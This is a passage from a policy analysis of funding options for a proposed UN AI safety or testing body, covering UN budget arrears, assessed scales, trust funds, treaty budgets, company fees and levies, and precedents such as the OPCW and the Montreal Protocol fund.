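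| About $4.2 billion | After the September payment | The same | Navarro |

The United States owed the regular budget $2.196 billion in February, including its bill for 2026. It then paid $160 million and, in September, another $725 million, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion. That is nine tenths of the $1.46 billion total, as the Indian diplomat said. The rest of the $4.2 billion is for peacekeeping.

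The United States is also close to the two years of arrears at which a state can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Its share is 22 per cent of the regular budget and about 27 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, so two years of dues come to roughly $4.3 billion. Losing the vote would embarrass an American government, but it might not persuade one that already rejects much of what the Assembly does to pay.

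Navarro thinks American critics have a legitimate case against duplicated mandates and bureaucratic sprawl. He adds that a government with objections can say what it is withholding and why, and then negotiate. Cutting posts does little about unpaid bills. Even if the UN halved its budget, it would be 22 per cent short if the United States still paid nothing.

### What else needs the money

An AI body funded from the regular budget would compete for money with human rights investigations, political missions, development work and legal services. Special political missions (civilian teams that mediate in conflicts or support fragile governments) would receive $423 million in 2027. The 2026 budget proposal included $53 million for resident coordinators, who lead the UN's development work in individual countries, and $50 million for the Peacebuilding Fund, according to Global Issues' *UN faces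 ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025).

The UN's budget choices can be painful even when the sums are small. Guterres's 2027 proposal would cut 60 posts from the UN mission in Afghanistan and give another $3.2 million to investigators collecting evidence of crimes committed there, according to Khaama Press' *Guterres Proposes 60 Job Cuts at UNAMA*. He also needs $22 million more for retired employees' health insurance, which the UN cannot easily refuse to pay.

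Peacekeeping has its own budget, $5.1 billion for the year from July 2026, and governments pay for most humanitarian aid through voluntary contributions. An AI body would not take money directly from either, but the same finance ministries would pay for all three, and peacekeeping and humanitarian aid are short of money. The UN owes about $483 million to countries, many of them poor, that supplied equipment for peacekeeping (United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*). The United States has ended most of its voluntary contributions to UN agencies and programmes, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

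Governments also use the budget to attack findings they dislike. In December 2025 Russia asked the Fifth Committee to refuse money for human rights investigations in Ukraine, Iran, Venezuela and other countries. It lost by 85 votes to 14, with 48 abstentions (United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*). Three months later the Committee also rejected a Russian attempt to stop funding for experts on Iran. An AI body that criticised a powerful country's laboratory could expect similar attempts to cut its funding every year. The investigators kept their money both times, which is encouraging, but they were not investigating China or the United States.

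### The bill for $100 million a year

If the Assembly added an AI testing institute with a budget of $100 million a year, it would cost the equivalent of about 2.9 per cent of the 2026 regular budget. Guterres hopes to cut the budget by $41 million in 2027, but with the institute it would grow by almost $60 million. To keep to his total, the UN would have to cut the equivalent of about 340 posts, at the 2027 core budget's average of $296,000 per post. That average includes rent, travel and other costs, so the UN could have to cut more jobs than that.

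The Assembly sets each member's share every three years, mainly according to national income, with a maximum of 22 per cent. The current scale covers 2025 to 2027. The table shows the largest payers' bills, along with India's, and what they would pay if the body had its own treaty and every UN member joined except one or both of the AI powers.

| Yearly bill, in millions of dollars | All UN members | Without the United States | Without the United States and China |
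|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| Japan | 6.9 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| France | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| India | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

If every country joined, those at the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would pay $1,000. The actual bills would differ slightly because the UN adjusts them for tax on its employees' pay. This adjustment helps explain why the gap between the American and Chinese bills for 2026 ($767 million and $635 million) is wider than their shares of 22 and 20 per cent alone would produce.

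None of these amounts would strain a large country's finances. Britain already plans to spend about $80 million a year on its own AI institute, roughly 20 times its share of the UN body. The United States would be the most likely to withhold its share, and the UN's rules wouldn't require other countries to replace the missing $22 million.

### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

Opponents can argue that the UN should first pay for the work it has already promised. People in Afghanistan or Sudan need help now, while an AI institute would address uncertain harms that it might not be able to prevent. Because the regular budget is shrinking, all of the institute's money would come from other UN work, and none from the companies that create the risk. The poorest people would probably lose most from those cuts.

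The usual reply compares the cost of a safety body with the harm it might prevent. If an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, a body that costs $100 million a year breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points:

Required reduction = yearly cost ÷ harm = $100 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.1 per cent

The body would have to lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. If many people might die, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

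This is a good argument for spending money on AI safety, but a weaker one for taking that money from the regular budget. Suppose $100 million spent on mediation prevents wars that would have done $400 million of damage. If the AI body takes that money, it has to prevent more than $400 million of harm to leave the world better off, which means lowering the chance of the $100 billion disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. With new money, 0.1 points would still be enough.

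Nobody knows how much a UN body would reduce the risk. The Panel found little evidence on how well existing AI rules work, and a testing institute without access to unreleased models might barely reduce the risk. The same $100 million might do more good at a national institute that already has access. A scientific secretariat at $5 million a year is easier to defend because it would use about 0.15 per cent of the regular budget and could do its job without anyone's permission.

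### A separate budget with the same debtors

A body with its own treaty would have its own assessed budget, so the Fifth Committee could not cut it and the UN's controller could not hold back its cash. It would still depend on its largest members to pay their dues. The United States takes part in the governing body of the International Labour Organization, a UN specialised agency, but has not paid its dues for 2024, 2025 or 2026. It owes about €280 million, or 70 per cent of all that the agency's members owe, according to El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026). Management has approved cutting 120 posts, and the staff union fears that up to 600 will go by the end of 2027.

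The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons and is not part of the UN, was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget in November 2026 and had used up a reserve of €8 million. It planned to pause operations in December and might have to stop destroying the weapons its inspectors had finally found in Syria (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). By October the United States had paid 20 per cent of its €17 million share for the year, and the unpaid remainder accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because the United States fell behind even though it supports the ban on chemical weapons and has long accused Syria of using them.

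A small budget is no safer from unpaid dues. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention share the cost of its meetings and four staff members, using a version of the UN scale. On a budget of $2 million, a country at the minimum rate owes about $20 a year. Members still fell so far behind in the late 2010s that they put the meetings and staff contracts at risk. In 2018 they set up a small reserve funded by voluntary contributions. In 2017, unpaid dues under the conventional weapons treaty had forced governments to cancel a meeting on autonomous weapons. Some of these debts came from neglect or slow paperwork, so an AI body would need a reserve even if every member supported it.

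### Trust funds and the danger of a few donors

Governments can fund the body without a treaty or a budget dispute by paying voluntarily into a trust fund. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, is funded this way. In 2017 the first Trump administration stopped US payments of about $2 million a year, which had made the United States the fund's largest donor. France and other European governments gave more, and the IPCC finished its report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC.

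The rescue was possible partly because the gap was only $2 million, which a few ministers can find without asking a parliament. If a donor withdrew $22 million from an AI testing institute, the other donors would have to find eleven times as much, probably in the middle of a budget year. Voluntary donors can also stop paying when they dislike a finding, or offer money only for subjects that interest them. The UN's AI Panel, which already relies on voluntary contributions, has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

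The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries is much more reliable. Every three years, members agree on a total and divide it among the richer countries according to the UN scale. They set $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on its committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group, so the donors cannot make decisions alone. A few countries, mostly former members of the Soviet bloc, fell far behind on their payments, but the fund has collected more than $4 billion since 1991.

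An AI body could copy the Montreal fund's three-year budget and balanced committee, but it would have more trouble giving governments a similar reason to pay. Each payment to the fund had a specific result, helping another country stop using a listed chemical. A testing institute would produce reports, some of which would criticise companies based in donor countries.

### Fees and levies on companies

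AI companies could pay fees instead. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN specialised agency, charges inventors and companies to process international patent and trademark applications. Fees provide more than 90 per cent of its income and members' dues only about 4 per cent, so a government's late payment has little effect on its finances.

An institute with a budget of $100 million a year that tested 30 models a year would have to charge about $3.3 million per model to cover its costs. Frontier developers can afford that, but they would need a reason to pay. WIPO's customers pay because a single application can start the process of getting a patent in more than 150 countries. A test would be worth as much to developers only if many governments accepted the result or refused to let untested models onto their markets. If testing stayed voluntary and half the developers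 declined, the fee would have to double or the institute would lose half its income.

Fees also threaten independence more in AI testing than in patents. National patent offices, not WIPO, decide who gets a patent, so WIPO has little to gain from pleasing an applicant. An AI institute would judge the products of the developers who pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad investments whose issuers were paying them. Governments should therefore set and collect the fee themselves, and give developers no choice of tester.

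A levy would not be tied to individual tests. If companies earned $50 billion a year from frontier models in participating countries, a levy of 0.2 per cent would raise $100 million. Similar levies already exist. Since 1978, companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea have paid into an international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the way the Commission calculated the charge and won on procedural grounds in September 2025, but the court left the charges in place while the Commission corrected the method.

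A global levy would be hard to agree on. In October 2025 governments at the International Maritime Organization postponed a planned charge on ships' emissions by a year, after the United States had threatened its supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. The United States would probably react at least as strongly to an international charge on American AI companies. A group of willing countries could, without American consent, collect a levy on sales in their own markets, as the EU does, and pass on the money. They would still risk American retaliation.

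### Guterres's fund for AI capacity

The largest sum the UN has discussed for AI would go to helping developing countries, not to a safety body. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres's *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in those countries. He pointed out that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue.

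Spread over ten years, $3 billion would be $300 million a year, about as much as governments now promise the Montreal fund, so the target is large but not absurd. But the Montreal fund helps countries meet their duties under a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and there is no comparable treaty for AI. Guterres was still describing his fund as a proposal in November.

The fund and a safety body would ask many of the same governments and companies for money, but they could also help each other. If the fund paid to train testers in developing countries, more governments could check models in their own languages and understand a UN report on those models. The fund should not pay for the safety body, because technology companies are among the likeliest donors and because poorer countries would have good reason to object if money promised for their development were spent on examining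 American and Chinese models.

### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Reliability | Independence | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | Poor while the largest payer withholds money | Good from companies; governments can attack it in yearly votes | Low for $100 million, fair for $5 million |
| Separate assessed budget | Better if its members want it, but the ILO and the OPCW are both short of money | Good from companies; large payers have influence | Needs a treaty; can start without the United States |
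| Voluntary trust fund | Fair for small sums, poor for large ones | Weak if a few donors dominate | High; donors can start at once |
| Three-year fund on the Montreal pattern | Good | Good with a balanced committee | Moderate; richer countries have to agree on a total |
| Fees for tests | Good if the law requires tests, otherwise poor | Weak unless governments set and collect the fees | Low worldwide, moderate in a large market such as the EU |
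| Levy on AI companies | Good once it is law | Fairly good, since payment does not depend on a test | Very low worldwide, moderate among willing countries |
| Guterres's AI fund | Unknown | Weak if companies are large donors | Moderate for training, low for testing |

The regular budget is the best way to fund a scientific secretariat, despite the crisis. The American share of a $5 million secretariat would be $1.1 million, which other governments could easily cover if the United States refused to pay. Because every member would pay something, the reports would be harder to dismiss as the work of a few donors.

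A testing institute or an inspectorate should not depend on the regular budget. Its founders could agree on contributions for three years at a time and add a levy in the markets they control. The body would also need a much larger reserve than the OPCW had. If a member that paid 22 per cent of a $100 million budget stopped paying for two years, the body would need $44 million to keep its staff and continue testing.
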